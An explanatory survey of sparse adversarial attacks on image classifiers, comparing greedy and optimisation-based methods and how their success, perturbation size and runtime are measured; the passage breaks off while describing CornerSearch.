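# Comparing greedy and optimisation-based sparse adversarial attacks on image classifiers

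## Sparse adversarial examples and why they are hard to find

A sparse adversarial attack changes a few pixels in an image to make an image classifier mislabel it. Researchers use these attacks mainly to measure how fragile a classifier is. If changing five pixels is enough to cause an error, the classifier is more fragile than one that requires fifty changes. Choosing which pixels to change is the hard part. Attacks fall into two broad families based on how they select pixels, and neither family works best on every model. Greedy attacks pick pixels by their immediate effect, while optimisation-based attacks search over all pixels at once and push most of the changes to zero.

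### Classifiers, gradients and adversarial examples

An image classifier takes the pixel values of an image and returns a score for each possible class, such as "cat" or "truck". These raw scores are the logits, and the class with the largest logit is the predicted label. Most of the classifiers in this field are convolutional neural networks, which compute the logits by passing small learned filters over the image in many layers. Write f_j(x) for the logit of class j on image x, and y for the correct class. The margin

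m(x) = f_y(x) − max_{j≠y} f_j(x)

is positive when the classifier is right and negative when it is wrong, so an attacker tries to push it below zero.

The gradient of the margin contains one number for each input value: the rate at which the margin changes when that value changes slightly. A backward pass through the network computes the whole gradient in about twice the time of a forward pass (the ordinary computation of the logits), so the gradient is a quick guide to which pixels matter. However, a sparse attack may turn a pixel from black to white, and for so large a change, the gradient at the starting point can be a poor guide to how the margin will change.

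NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines an adversarial example as a modified test sample that resembles the original but alters the model's prediction. The difference between the two images is the perturbation, written δ. The best-studied attacks change nearly every pixel by an amount too small to notice. A sparse perturbation changes very few pixels, but often by a large amount, so people can frequently see it. Sparse perturbations also have plausible physical counterparts, such as raindrops reflecting the sun on a stop sign (Modas, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2018, *SparseFool*) and broken pixels in LED screens (Zhong and Liu, 2024, *Sparse-PGD*).

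### Two ways to state the problem

The minimum-norm problem asks for the smallest perturbation that causes an error. In the form that Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024), in *σ-zero*, use, it reads:

minimise ‖δ‖₀ subject to label(x + δ) ≠ y and x + δ ∈ [0,1]^d

Here ‖δ‖₀, the l0 norm, is the number of nonzero entries in δ, and d is the number of input values. The last condition keeps every value within the valid brightness range, scaled to [0, 1].

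The fixed-budget problem sets a limit k in advance and asks only for some error within it:

find δ with ‖δ‖₀ ≤ k, label(x + δ) ≠ y and x + δ ∈ [0,1]^d

Zhong and Liu recast this as maximising a loss, a number that grows as the classifier does worse on the correct class. An algorithm can increase the loss gradually, which it could not do with the original yes-or-no question.

If attacks found exact solutions, the two problems would be interchangeable. For example, if the smallest successful perturbation changes 12 entries, the smallest sufficient budget is also 12. Actual attacks are inexact, and one designed for the first problem may do poorly on the second, but an attack can be converted from one problem to the other. To compare their method with the "one-pixel attack", which changes exactly k pixels, Modas and colleagues ran the one-pixel attack with k = 1 and raised k until it caused a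 misclassification.

The legal range of pixel values can decide whether a sparse attack succeeds, though it matters little for dense perturbations. Modas and colleagues attacked VGG-16, a convolutional network for ImageNet photographs, with a fast method that ignored the range. The method fooled the network almost every time while changing 0.037% of the pixels on average. Once they clipped the altered pixels to valid colours, the success rate fell to 13%.

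The two statements also don't define what counts as one change. A colour pixel has three channel values, or features, for red, green and blue. Cinà and colleagues count changed features, while Zhong and Liu count a pixel as changed if any of its channels changes. A budget of 20 pixels therefore allows up to 60 changed features, so numbers from the two conventions can't be compared directly.

### Why the choice of pixels is hard

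Suppose an attacker may change 20 of the 1,024 pixels in an image from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. The number of possible supports, meaning sets of pixels to change, is 1,024 choose 20, or about 5.5 × 10^41. Testing a billion supports per second would take more than 10^25 years, even without searching over new colours. Even for a budget of 5 pixels in a 28 × 28 image, Deng, He and colleagues (2026), in *FocusBranch*, put the number of supports at about 2.4 × 10^12.

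Gradient descent does not apply directly either. The l0 norm stays the same as the change to a pixel shrinks from 0.5 to 0.1 and drops by one only when the change reaches zero, so it has no slope to follow. The set of permitted perturbations is also non-convex, because under a limit of 20 pixels, the average of two permitted perturbations may alter 40.

A search over a huge number of combinations can still be easy. For example, a linear classifier with two classes decides by the sign of w·x + b. Each feature can lower this score by some maximum amount, regardless of the other features. An attacker can therefore sort the features by this amount and change them in order, largest first, until the sign flips. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) uses this argument to show that the problem is easy for linear models with yes-or-no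 features.

The argument fails for neural networks because pixels interact. Consider a margin of 0.5 − max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1), with both features starting at 0. Raising only one feature to 1 leaves the margin at 0.5, but raising both to 1 lowers it to −0.5, which is an error. A search that tries one feature at a time finds no first step that reduces the margin, and the gradient at the start is also zero. The function max(0, z) is the ReLU, the building block of most of these networks.

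Barceló and colleagues proved that it is NP-complete to decide, given a ReLU network, an input and a number k, whether changing at most k features can alter the output. Their proof translates a known hard problem into this one: vertex cover, the problem of deciding whether some k nodes of a graph touch every edge. A fast method that always found the sparsest attack would therefore also solve vertex cover and every other problem in the class NP, which most computer scientists think is impossible. The proof uses binary inputs, and the problem is already hard for networks with only a few layers.

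Papers on sparse attacks usually assume that the problem is NP-hard and cite older work on sparse approximation. Bruckstein, Donoho and Elad (2009) explain in *From Sparse Solutions of Systems of Equations to Sparse Modeling of Signals* that solving a system of linear equations Ax = b with as few nonzero unknowns as possible is NP-hard in general. The analogy is a little loose, because fooling a two-class linear classifier involves a single linear condition, which sorting can handle, whereas the hard cases in sparse approximation involve many equations at once. The theorem about networks supports the claim better.

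The theorem implies that, unless P = NP, no algorithm finds the sparsest adversarial example in polynomial time for every network and every image. Barceló and colleagues list this worst-case focus among the limitations of their work, and networks that people actually train may be much easier than the ones in the proof. The theorem also does not rule out an attack that routinely changes 12 pixels where the optimum is 11. However, nobody running such an attack could tell how close it came, because a successful attack gives only an upper bound on the minimum.

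A lower bound requires a proof that no perturbation of a given size works, and current methods can prove this only for small numbers of pixels. Deng and colleagues divide the possible pixel sets into groups and bound the margin over each group, splitting any group whose bound is too loose. They tested 13 fairly small networks on images for which no successful attack within the budget was known. Their method proved robustness for 99.8% of these cases at three pixels, 86.6% at five and about 57% at six. On their one CIFAR-10 network, they tried only three pixels and proved robustness for four images out of five. At the larger budgets common in attack research, the only practical way to check an attack is to compare it with other attacks.

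### The two families

Signal processing researchers faced the same obstacle earlier, and Bruckstein and colleagues describe two ways to avoid exhaustive search. One adds a single term at a time, choosing whichever most reduces the remaining error. The other replaces the count of nonzero entries with a smoother quantity, such as the sum of absolute values (the l1 norm), and solves the resulting problem. Sparse attacks can be similarly divided into greedy and optimisation-based methods.

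Greedy attacks build or edit the support step by step. At each step, they score candidate pixels, by gradient or by trying them out, and change the one or few that help most. Some greedy attacks instead propose random swaps and keep only those that improve the measured loss. Every intermediate image is already sparse, which is an advantage, and checking the actual loss reveals when a promising pixel doesn't help. However, greedy attacks can miss pixels that work only as a pair, as in the toy example.

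Optimisation-based attacks adjust all pixels together by following the gradient of a loss that rewards misclassification, with an added penalty or constraint that favours sparsity. Because the l0 norm has no usable gradient, they replace it with the l1 norm, a smooth approximation of the count, or a step that sets small entries to zero. They can change many pixels in one iteration, so they can find combinations of pixels that work together. However, they depend more on the gradient than greedy attacks do, and a dense perturbation that works may fail once its small entries are removed.

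For linear systems, a theorem gives a condition under which both approaches succeed. Let μ be the largest normalised overlap between any two columns of the matrix A. If some solution has fewer than ½(1 + 1/μ) nonzero entries, both the greedy method and l1 minimisation find it exactly. Beyond that limit, the greedy method can fail badly, returning a dense answer where a sparse one exists. Bruckstein and colleagues warn that the two methods can behave differently in practice even though they share this condition. The theorem does not cover either family of attacks, because a neural network is not a fixed matrix, so the comparison between them rests mostly on experiments.

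The two families also overlap. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) describes all attacks with a pixel budget as local searches, each with a rule for proposing a new state and a rule for accepting it. In these terms, an attack can use the gradient to propose states and still accept them greedily.

### Targets, access and training

An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce a particular one, such as "truck" for a picture of a cat. A targeted attack needs at least as many changes, because the smallest untargeted perturbation is the smallest one across all wrong classes. The minimum-norm and fixed-budget problems above are both untargeted. A targeted version replaces label(x + δ) ≠ y with label(x + δ) = t, where t is the target label.

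A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the model, including its parameters, so they can compute gradients. A black-box attacker can only submit images and read the outputs. NIST describes black-box attacks as the more practical threat and gives worst-case testing as the main reason to study white-box ones. Black-box methods are also useful for testing, because misleading gradients cannot affect a search that doesn't use them.

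The models under attack are either standard models, which learn from ordinary images, or robust models, which mostly come from adversarial training. In adversarial training, the trainer attacks each batch of images and updates the network on the attacked versions. The choice of attack strongly affects how robust the model becomes. Zhong and Liu report that models trained against PGD₀, an early sparse attack, have poor robustness to stronger sparse attacks.

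### Datasets and shared models

Most of the experiments use images from three collections. MNIST contains greyscale handwritten digits. CIFAR-10 contains colour photographs of animals and vehicles in ten classes. ImageNet has a thousand classes of larger photographs, which researchers usually scale and crop to 224 × 224 pixels.

| Dataset | Image size | Pixels | Features | Ways to choose 20 pixels |
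|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 28 × 28, grey | 784 | 784 | 2.5 × 10^39 |
| CIFAR-10 | 32 × 32, colour | 1,024 | 3,072 | 5.5 × 10^41 |
| ImageNet | 224 × 224, colour | 50,176 | 150,528 | 4 × 10^75 |

MNIST and CIFAR-10 each have 10,000 test images, and attack papers often use all of them. Attacking every ImageNet image would take too much computation, so papers use a sample. Modas and colleagues used 4,000 images, and Cinà and colleagues used 1,000.

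Many of the robust models come from RobustBench, a public leaderboard and model collection. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues introduced it in *RobustBench* because error-prone evaluations had led researchers to overestimate robustness. The site ranks more than 120 models and offers over 80 for download. Its benchmarks began with common image corruptions and with perturbations limited by their largest single change (l-infinity) or their Euclidean length (l2). A high rank there is no evidence that a model resists few-pixel changes. Research groups studying sparse attacks can use the collection to test on identical networks.

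### Why a weak attack misleads

A successful attack produces an image that proves the model errs, but a failed attack can mean either that the model is robust or that the attack was poor, and the result alone doesn't show which. A weak attack therefore makes a model look more robust than it is. Cinà and colleagues warn that fast but inaccurate attacks spread a "false sense of security" and hold back the development of defences.

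The error can be large. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* reports results for two CIFAR-10 models trained specifically to resist sparse perturbations. The gradient-based attack sPGD left 75–84% of the images unbroken, while Sparse-RS, a random search with greedy acceptance, left only 35–61%. Testing with sPGD alone would therefore have made these models look far safer than they were. On XCiT, an ImageNet transformer (a network built on attention layers), sPGD was the stronger attack at a budget of 50 pixels, leaving 30.5% unbroken compared with 40.3% for Sparse-RS. To address this problem, Zhong and Liu proposed sparse-AutoAttack, an ensemble that runs two versions of sPGD together with Sparse-RS and counts an image as broken if any of the three breaks it.

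## How success, perturbation size and runtime are measured

To compare two attacks, a tester must decide what counts as an error and how to measure perturbation size and computation. There are several conventions for each, and the choice can change which attack looks better.

### The four norms

Let δᵢ be the change to one colour value of an image, on a scale from 0 to 1. Four norms measure the whole perturbation:

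- l0: the number of entries with δᵢ ≠ 0
- l1: the sum of all |δᵢ|
- l2: the square root of the sum of all δᵢ²
- l-infinity: the largest |δᵢ|

Suppose one perturbation changes four values by 0.5 each, and another changes a hundred values by 0.02 each.

| Perturbation | l0 | l1 | l2 | l-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 values changed by 0.5 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 100 values changed by 0.02 | 100 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.02 |

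An l1 budget of 2 allows both a perturbation that changes a few values by a large amount and one that changes many values by a small amount. A limit of ten changed values allows only the first, and a limit of 8/255 (about 0.03) on the change to each value allows only the second. Optimisation-based attacks often minimise the l1 norm as a substitute for the l0 norm (the number of changed values), but a low l1 norm does not by itself show that a perturbation is sparse.

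### Pixels and features

The l0 norm can count either pixels or features, and no fixed factor converts one count into the other. For example, a perturbation that changes 30 features in an RGB image could change anywhere from 10 to 30 pixels.

The choice between counting features and counting pixels also affects which perturbation an attack should produce. Suppose an attack can fool a model by changing either the red value of 30 pixels or all three colour values of 12 pixels. The first option changes 30 features in 30 pixels, while the second changes 36 features in 12 pixels. An attack that minimises the number of changed features should therefore choose the first, and one that minimises the number of changed pixels should choose the second.

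A tester who has saved the attacked images can count the changed pixels afterwards. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* does this for σ-zero, an optimisation-based attack that minimises the number of changed features. It runs σ-zero as usual and counts an image as broken if at most k pixels differ from the original. The pixel count is then correct, but σ-zero is at a disadvantage because its objective doesn't reward concentrating changes in the same pixels.

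Some papers instead report density, the share of pixels that the attack changes. Song and Jung (2026), in *Density Feedback Control for Transferability of Generative Sparse Adversarial Attacks*, count a pixel as changed if any of its channels changes, and aim for a density of 10%. On a 224 × 224 image, that is about 5,018 pixels, roughly a hundred times the 50-pixel budget in some other ImageNet tests of attacks also called "sparse".

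### Success rate and robust accuracy

For each image x, let d(x) be the size of the smallest successful perturbation that the attack found, with d(x) = ∞ if it found none. The success rate at budget k over n images is

ASR(k) = (number of images with d(x) ≤ k) / n

One run of a minimum-norm attack gives this rate for every k. A fixed-budget attack usually needs a separate run for each budget, because an error found with 50 changed pixels doesn't show whether 20 would have been enough.

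Robust accuracy is the share of all test images that the model classifies correctly and the attack fails to break. It equals one minus the success rate only if both are calculated over the same images. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, tested a robust ImageNet transformer that classified 731 of 1,000 images correctly before any attack. If an attack broke 150 of those 731, its success rate over the 731 would be 20.5%, and the model's robust accuracy over all 1,000 would be 58.1%.

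Shirian and colleagues calculate success rates over correctly classified images only. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, a benchmark of gradient-based attacks, instead define robust accuracy as 1 − ASR(k), which requires counting an image the model already misclassifies as a success with a perturbation of size zero. The attack in the example would then have a success rate of 41.9%, about twice as high, without fooling the model on any more images. The two conventions differ most for models with low clean accuracy, which robust models often have.

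With no limit on the perturbation, the success rate should reach 100%, since an attacker could replace the whole image with one from another class. A lower rate suggests a fault in the attack or its code. Testers also need to check the images that an attack returns. Some implementations return the perturbation from the last iteration even if an earlier one was smaller, so *AttackBench* keeps the best perturbation from the entire run. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* rechecks every success with a fresh forward pass and counts it only if the model makes an error, at most k pixels differ, and all values lie between 0 and 1.

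Small differences in success can be noise, so it helps to use a paired test, which looks only at images that one attack breaks and the other does not. On a standard CIFAR-10 model with a budget of five pixels, robust accuracy was 5.7% under the ensemble sparse-AutoAttack and 6.0% under GRS, the attack that *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* introduces. Of the 2,000 images, the ensemble broke 20 that GRS did not, and GRS broke 14 that the ensemble did not, which is not a statistically significant difference. Results also vary with the random seed. On five ImageNet models, robust accuracy under GRS had a standard deviation of 0.2 to 0.5 percentage points over three seeds.

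### How averages can reward failure

A paper may report the mean number of changed pixels over successful attacks, which favours an attack that fails on hard images. Suppose attack X succeeds on 60 of 100 images, changing 10 pixels in each. Attack Y succeeds on the same 60 with 10 pixels each, and on the other 40 with 35 pixels each. The mean is 10 pixels for X and 20 for Y, so X scores better despite failing on 40 images.

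| Measure | Attack X | Attack Y |
|---|---|---|
| Mean pixels over successes | 10 | 20 |
| Median pixels, failures set to infinity | 10 | 10 |
| Success rate at 10 pixels | 60% | 60% |
| Success rate at 35 pixels | 60% | 100% |

Averaging perturbation size over only the images an attack breaks can make a stronger attack look worse. Suppose attack X breaks 60 images with a mean perturbation size of 10, while attack Y matches X on those images and breaks 40 more with a mean of 35. Y does at least as well as X on every image, yet its mean is twice as high: (60 × 10 + 40 × 35) / 100 = 20. A tester can remove this bias by averaging only over images that both attacks broke, where each has a mean of 10, and reporting the success rates alongside.

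*σ-zero* (Cinà et al.) instead reports the median l0 norm over all test images, with failures set to infinity so that they can never improve the score. The median is easy to interpret as the budget at which the attack succeeds on half the images. If an attack breaks fewer than half, its median is infinite. But the median ignores how the attack does on the harder half of the images, so two attacks can have the same median even if one fails on many more of those images.

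The full curve of robust accuracy against budget distinguishes the two attacks. Both leave 40% of the images unbroken from 10 pixels onwards, but Y breaks the rest at 35 pixels. *AttackBench* summarises such curves in an optimality score, which compares each attack with the best result that any tested attack found for each image.

An attack's mean perturbation size can also be close to the target while many of its perturbations exceed it. Song and Jung studied generator-based attacks, which train a neural network to produce a perturbation for any image it receives. With generators trained against ResNet-50, two existing attacks, GPG and TSAA, had mean densities of 11.69% and 10.86%, close to the 10% target. However, more than 60% of their perturbations exceeded 10%, because the generators changed more pixels in some images than in others.

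GPG succeeded on about 21% of images and TSAA on about 16%, averaged over the ten networks. When Song and Jung counted only perturbations within the 10% budget, these rates fell to 7.95% and 6.41%. Both are lower than the 12.82% achieved by PGD₀, which enforces its budget on every image. Limiting the average density to 10% is therefore much less strict than limiting each image to 10%.

### What an l1 budget leaves open

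Attacks with an l1 budget tend to put large changes on a few values. Shirian and colleagues tested whether they need to. They kept the l1 budget B fixed and added a cap c on the change to any single value:

‖δ‖₁ ≤ B, ‖δ‖∞ ≤ c and x + δ ∈ [0,1]^d

A cap of 1 has no effect because no value can change by more than 1. Lower caps force the attack to spread the same budget over more values.

After each step, the attack moves the proposed perturbation v to the nearest point that satisfies all three conditions. This projection has an exact solution, which shrinks every entry of v towards zero by the same amount λ, sets entries smaller than λ in magnitude to zero, and then clips the result to the cap and the valid colour range. If clipping alone meets the l1 budget B, λ is zero. Otherwise the algorithm finds λ by bisection, repeatedly halving an interval until the perturbation's l1 norm equals B.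 Bisection works because the l1 norm never rises as λ grows.

For example, suppose the proposed changes are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, B = 0.8, and the colour range restricts none of them. Without a cap, λ = 0.3 gives 0.6, 0.2 and 0. With a cap of 0.4, λ = 0.1 gives 0.4, 0.4 and 0, so the budget the first value can no longer use goes to the second. Clipping the uncapped answer to 0.4 would instead give 0.4, 0.2 and 0, leaving a quarter of the budget unused.

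On a CIFAR-10 network with a cap of 16/255, the attack APGD-L1 succeeded on 92.21% of images when it applied the cap at every step, but on only 46.72% when the researchers clipped its finished perturbations instead. For another attack, FMN-L1, the same change reduced the success rate from 91.94% to 3.83%.

To measure how widely a perturbation spreads, Shirian and colleagues use its effective support:

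S_eff = ‖δ‖₁² / ‖δ‖₂²

In the example at the start of this section, the four changes of 0.5 give 2² / 1² = 4, and the hundred changes of 0.02 give 2² / 0.2² = 100. When all changes are equal, effective support is the number of changed values. When they are unequal, small changes add little to it. Adding a hundred changes of 0.001 to the four changes of 0.5 raises the l0 norm from 4 to 104, but the effective support only from 4 to about 4.4. Effective support is therefore a good measure of how concentrated a perturbation is, but a poor check on a strict pixel budget.

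The main experiment tested three gradient-based attacks on six standard models, giving 18 settings. Two of the models classify CIFAR-10 images, two classify CIFAR-100 (a similar collection with 100 classes) and two, one of them a transformer, classify ImageNet photographs. The l1 budget was 4 for the CIFAR images and 20 for ImageNet. In each setting, the researchers tried caps from 64/255 down to 2/255 and selected the tightest one that kept at least 95% of the attack's uncapped success.

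Every setting met this condition with a cap of 32/255 or less. At the selected caps, the attacks kept a median of 97.02% of their uncapped success. The typical largest change fell by a median of 79.73%, and effective support rose by 176.56%. The 97% is partly due to the selection rule, which excluded anything below 95%. The low caps are better evidence that these attacks don't need large changes.

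The capped attacks could have looked less concentrated simply because they used less of their budget. To check, the researchers gave the uncapped APGD-L1 the same l1 norm that the capped version had used on each image. On an ImageNet ResNet-50, the median largest change was still 0.4569 without the cap, compared with 0.0157 with it, and the median effective support was 215 without the cap and 1,770 with it. The capped perturbations are not sparse in the l0 sense, because using an l1 budget of 20 with changes of at most 4/255 per value requires changing at least 1,275 values. Success under an l1 budget therefore doesn't show that a model is vulnerable to changes in a few pixels.

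Retention also depends on how good the uncapped run was. On the ImageNet transformer, APGD-L1 succeeded on 63.50% of images without a cap, 78.75% with a cap of 32/255 and 67.25% with the selected cap of 4/255. Any perturbation that satisfies a cap is also allowed without one, so the uncapped run must have missed some solutions. In a separate test on ResNet-50, the advantage of a capped run over an uncapped one shrank from 4 percentage points to 2 when each had five attempts instead of one. The results for SLIDE, the third attack, have a further uncertainty because its capped and uncapped versions use different projection methods.

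Robust models followed no such regular pattern when Shirian and colleagues ran APGD-L1 and SLIDE on four of them. On a CIFAR-10 model trained to resist l1 attacks, APGD-L1 met the 95% condition with a cap of 32/255, though it succeeded on under 9% of images with or without the cap. On a model trained against several norms, both attacks needed a looser cap of 64/255. On two transformers trained against l-infinity attacks, APGD-L1 met the condition only without a cap. This is plausible, since these models were trained to resist small changes spread over the whole image. However, SLIDE met it with a cap of 64/255 on the CIFAR-10 transformer and 4/255 on the ImageNet one. Large changes seem to matter more on some robust models, but how much depends on the attack.

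### Iterations, queries and forward-pass units

The simplest measure of computation is the number of iterations, but one attack's iteration can require several times as much computation as another's. Most gradient attacks run one forward and one backward pass per iteration, while a random search such as Sparse-RS runs only a forward pass. Papers that compare them often count queries, defined as the total number of forward and backward passes. In work on black-box attacks, a query is instead one image submitted to the model. Forward-pass units count a backward pass as two forward passes, which is closer to the computation it requires.

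| Measure | Gradient attack, 1,000 iterations | Random search, 1,000 iterations |
|---|---|---|
| Forward passes | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Backward passes | 1,000 | 0 |
| Queries | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Forward-pass units | 3,000 | 1,000 |

Whether a comparison is fair depends on whether computation is counted in queries or forward-pass units. In *σ-zero*, Cinà and colleagues gave Sparse-RS 2,000 steps for every 1,000 iterations of the gradient attacks, which equalises queries. Equalising forward-pass units would have given it 3,000 steps. An iteration of GRS or of the gradient attack sPGD also takes 3 forward-pass units. An iteration of Sparse-AutoAttack takes up to 7, with 3 for each of its two sPGD runs and 1 for Sparse-RS.

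*AttackBench* limits every attack to 2,000 passes per image. It places the model in a wrapper that counts forward and backward passes without altering the attack's code. Once an attack reaches the limit, the wrapper returns correct predictions and zero gradients, so the attack cannot progress further. Counting passes instead of iterations accounts for differences in the computation each iteration requires. For example, some implementations of the FAB and CW attacks compute the gradients of two logits separately, which takes two backward passes per iteration instead of one.

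In this benchmark, fixed-budget attacks must divide their passes among several budgets to find the smallest one that works. For l0 attacks, the search starts at 100 features, doubles the budget after a failure or halves it after a success, and then narrows the range by bisection. Ten search steps share 2,000 passes, so an ordinary gradient attack gets only about 100 iterations at each budget. A method designed for one long run at a known budget may therefore look worse here than in its intended use.

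### Seconds and what changes them

Users care about runtime in seconds, which units predict poorly across different programs. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* timed 10,000 iterations of each attack on three CIFAR-10 models, using the same graphics processor. The projected version of sPGD took 117–172 seconds per 1,000 images and Sparse-RS took 277–423, even though sPGD uses three times as many units. The official Sparse-RS code evidently spends much of its time on work other than passes through the network.

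The paper also reports that GRS ran 3.7 to 5.0 times faster than the three members of sparse-AutoAttack together, although going by the units, the ratio would be only 7 to 3, or about 2.3. Slow Sparse-RS code explains much of the difference. The ensemble's measured time also includes running all three attacks on every image. In normal use, later attacks run only on images that the earlier ones failed to break, so GRS's practical advantage is smaller.

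Runtime can differ just as much between two versions of the same algorithm. On one robust CIFAR-10 model, Cinà and colleagues measured 860.6 seconds for the original code of APGD_t, a targeted l1 attack, with roughly 1,400 passes, and 190.5 seconds for a library version with roughly 1,300. The target model matters even more. In *AttackBench*, σ-zero used nearly 2,000 passes on every CIFAR-10 model but took 4.3 seconds on one and 292.2 on another, because a pass through a large network takes longer.

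Runtimes in seconds are not comparable across *AttackBench*, *σ-zero* and the GRS paper because their hardware and batch sizes differ. For CIFAR-10, *AttackBench* used NVIDIA V100 graphics processors in a shared cluster with a batch size of 128, *σ-zero* used an A100 with a batch size of 32, and the GRS paper used an L40 with a batch size of 500. A graphics processor handles many images in parallel, so a larger batch usually lowers the time per image until the processor is fully occupied or runs out of memory. Reporting memory use, as *σ-zero* does, helps show whether an attack can use large batches.

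A fixed-budget attack can stop as soon as the model misclassifies the image. A minimum-norm attack often continues searching for a smaller perturbation. VFGA, a minimum-norm attack that stops early, used an average of 142 passes on one robust CIFAR-10 model in *AttackBench* and 804 on another. Its speed depends on how easily the model fails, so an average over easy models understates its runtime on harder ones. Stopping early saves little time in a batch unless the program removes the finished images and continues with the rest.

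**Restarts.** Running an attack from several random starting points multiplies its maximum computation by the number of starts, but can find errors that a single run misses. In one CIFAR-10 test by Shirian and colleagues, five restarts raised the success of APGD-L1 from 95.58% to 98.08%. Restarts can also be a better use of computation than a longer run. On 9 of 13 CIFAR-10 configurations, two 10,000-step runs of an earlier version of GRS broke more images than one 23,000-step run, with slightly less computation.

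When passes are limited, restarts can leave too few for the rest of the attack. The ART library's version of APGD uses five starting points by default, whereas the original uses one. In *AttackBench*, the extra starts used up the allowed passes before the ART version had tried smaller perturbation budgets, and it scored far below the original code on optimality.

Some attacks tune a hyperparameter separately for each image, and their runtime should include that tuning. CW, for instance, searches for the weight that balances misclassification against perturbation size, and runs a new optimisation for each value it tries. When a hyperparameter is instead tuned once for all images, papers rarely include the tuning time in the runtime per image.

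One-off tuning can also distort the success rate if it uses the test images. GRS was tuned by comparing nine variants on 500 ImageNet images, and its success was then measured on 1,000 different ones. On the two models used for tuning, the chosen variant lowered robust accuracy by 3.2 and 1.8 percentage points on the tuning images and by 2.3 and 2.8 points on the new ones, so the improvement carried over.

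### The training cost of generator-based attacks

A trained generator produces a perturbation in a single pass, without optimising anything for the new image. Song and Jung describe TSAA as substantially faster than gradient-based attacks for this reason. But this speed leaves out the training. If training costs T and generating one perturbation costs t, the full cost per image over n attacked images is

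t + T/n

All the generators in their study trained for 15 epochs, or passes through the ImageNet training set of about 1.28 million images, which amounts to some 19 million image presentations. If each presentation needs a forward and a backward pass through the classifier under attack, and the generator's own computation is ignored, training takes roughly 58 million forward-pass units. Averaged over the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, that is around 1,150 units per image, less than the 3,000 units of a gradient attack with 1,000 iterations. For a sample of 1,000 images, the average rises to about 58,000. The generator requires less computation than the gradient attack only after roughly 19,000 images.

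Failed and repeated training runs belong in T as well. The density of a generator's perturbations depends on the weight of a sparsity penalty, and the right weight for a target density isn't known in advance. According to Song and Jung, reaching a target density takes repeated training runs for TSAA and further tuning with a new weight for GPG. Their method adjusts the weight after each epoch and came within one percentage point of the target in a single run. However, they had to lower the starting weight for TSAA after the default drove the density to zero.

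A tester can fairly spread a generator's training time over all the images and models it attacks. A new target density or dataset usually requires more training, and that time should count towards the new test.

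## Greedy and random-search attacks

Some greedy attacks score pixels with derivatives, while others try different colours and check the network's output. Only some can undo a change that turns out to be unnecessary.

### Scoring features with derivatives

The Jacobian-based saliency map attack, or JSMA, is a white-box attack that pushes an image towards a chosen target class t. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, introduced it and tested it on MNIST digits. At each step, the attack computes the Jacobian, which holds the derivative of every class score F_j with respect to every input feature x_i. It then reduces these derivatives to two numbers per feature:

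- α_i = ∂F_t/∂x_i, the effect on the target class
- β_i = Σ_{j≠t} ∂F_j/∂x_i, the combined effect on all other classes

Brightening feature i helps if it raises the target score (α_i > 0) and lowers the others (β_i < 0). The saliency score is therefore α_i · |β_i| in that case and zero otherwise.

Very few features meet both conditions, so in practice JSMA scores pairs of features, adding their α values and their β values. Papernot and colleagues give the example of one pixel with α = 5 and β = 0.1 and another with α = −0.5 and β = −6. Neither pixel meets both conditions alone, but the pair has α = 4.5 and β = −5.9, for a score of about 26.6.

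JSMA raises both pixels in the best pair to full brightness, removes them from the candidates and recomputes the derivatives. It stops when the model predicts the target class or when it reaches a limit on changed pixels. In the main MNIST experiments this limit was 14.5% of the image, which allows 112 changed pixels in 56 steps.

The derivatives come from the scores before the softmax, the final operation that turns scores into probabilities. Papernot and colleagues found that the softmax made the derivatives extreme. Using probabilities would also make β redundant, because they add up to one, so β_i would always equal −α_i.

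Papernot and colleagues describe JSMA as a "best-first heuristic search without backtracking". Once it brightens a pixel, the pixel stays bright. The user must choose the target class and decide in advance whether to brighten or darken pixels. *Maximal Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack* (2018) introduced a variant that needs neither choice.

Searching pairs of features becomes impractical on large images. An MNIST image has about 307,000 pairs, and a 224 × 224 colour image has 11.3 billion. Scoring single features avoids this problem, but *Stochastic sparse adversarial attacks* (Césaire, Schott and colleagues, 2020) shows an ImageNet example in which a one-feature version of JSMA had barely changed the class probabilities after more than 3,000 steps. The paper attributes such failures to always changing a feature by the maximum amount. One image is weak evidence for that explanation, which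 motivated the design of the paper's own attack, VFGA (Voting Folded Gaussian Attack).

VFGA uses the derivative to choose a feature and random noise to choose the size of the change. In the targeted version, each step goes as follows:

1. For every feature, multiply the derivative of the target probability by the room the feature has to move, which is 1 − x_i upwards and x_i downwards.
2. Select the most promising feature to raise and the most promising one to lower.
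3. Draw ten random amounts for each, and clip the results to the valid range.
4. Run the network on all 20 candidate images and keep the one with the highest target probability.
5. Exclude the changed feature from later steps.

The untargeted version lowers the probability of the correct class instead.

Ranking features by derivative alone can give a different order from ranking them by estimated gain, which also depends on how far each feature can move. Raising a feature from 0.9 to the maximum of 1 with a derivative of 4 gives an estimated gain of 0.4, while raising one from 0.2 to 1 with a derivative of 1 gives 0.8.

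The random amounts come from a folded Gaussian, the absolute value of a normally distributed number, whose standard deviation before folding is the feature's distance from its limit. Ordinary Gaussian noise raises a feature as often as it lowers it, so the first-order effects cancel and the average result depends on second derivatives. Folding keeps the changes in one direction, so the expected gain from raising feature i is roughly √(2/π) · (1 − x_i) · ∂F_t/∂x_i, which requires only the ordinary gradient. About two-thirds of the draws stay within the valid range, and clipping reduces the rest to the largest allowed change.

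VFGA picks the best of the 20 candidates without comparing them with the current image, so it can accept a candidate that is worse than that image.

### Trying out colours on the network

CornerSearch, a black-box attack introduced by Croce and Hein (2019) in *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks*, ranks pixels using only the model's class scores. It sets each pixel in turn to each of the eight corners of the RGB colour cube, where every channel is either 0 or 1, and records the scores. For a greyscale image, it tries only black and white. If one of these single-pixel changes causes an error, the attack stops.

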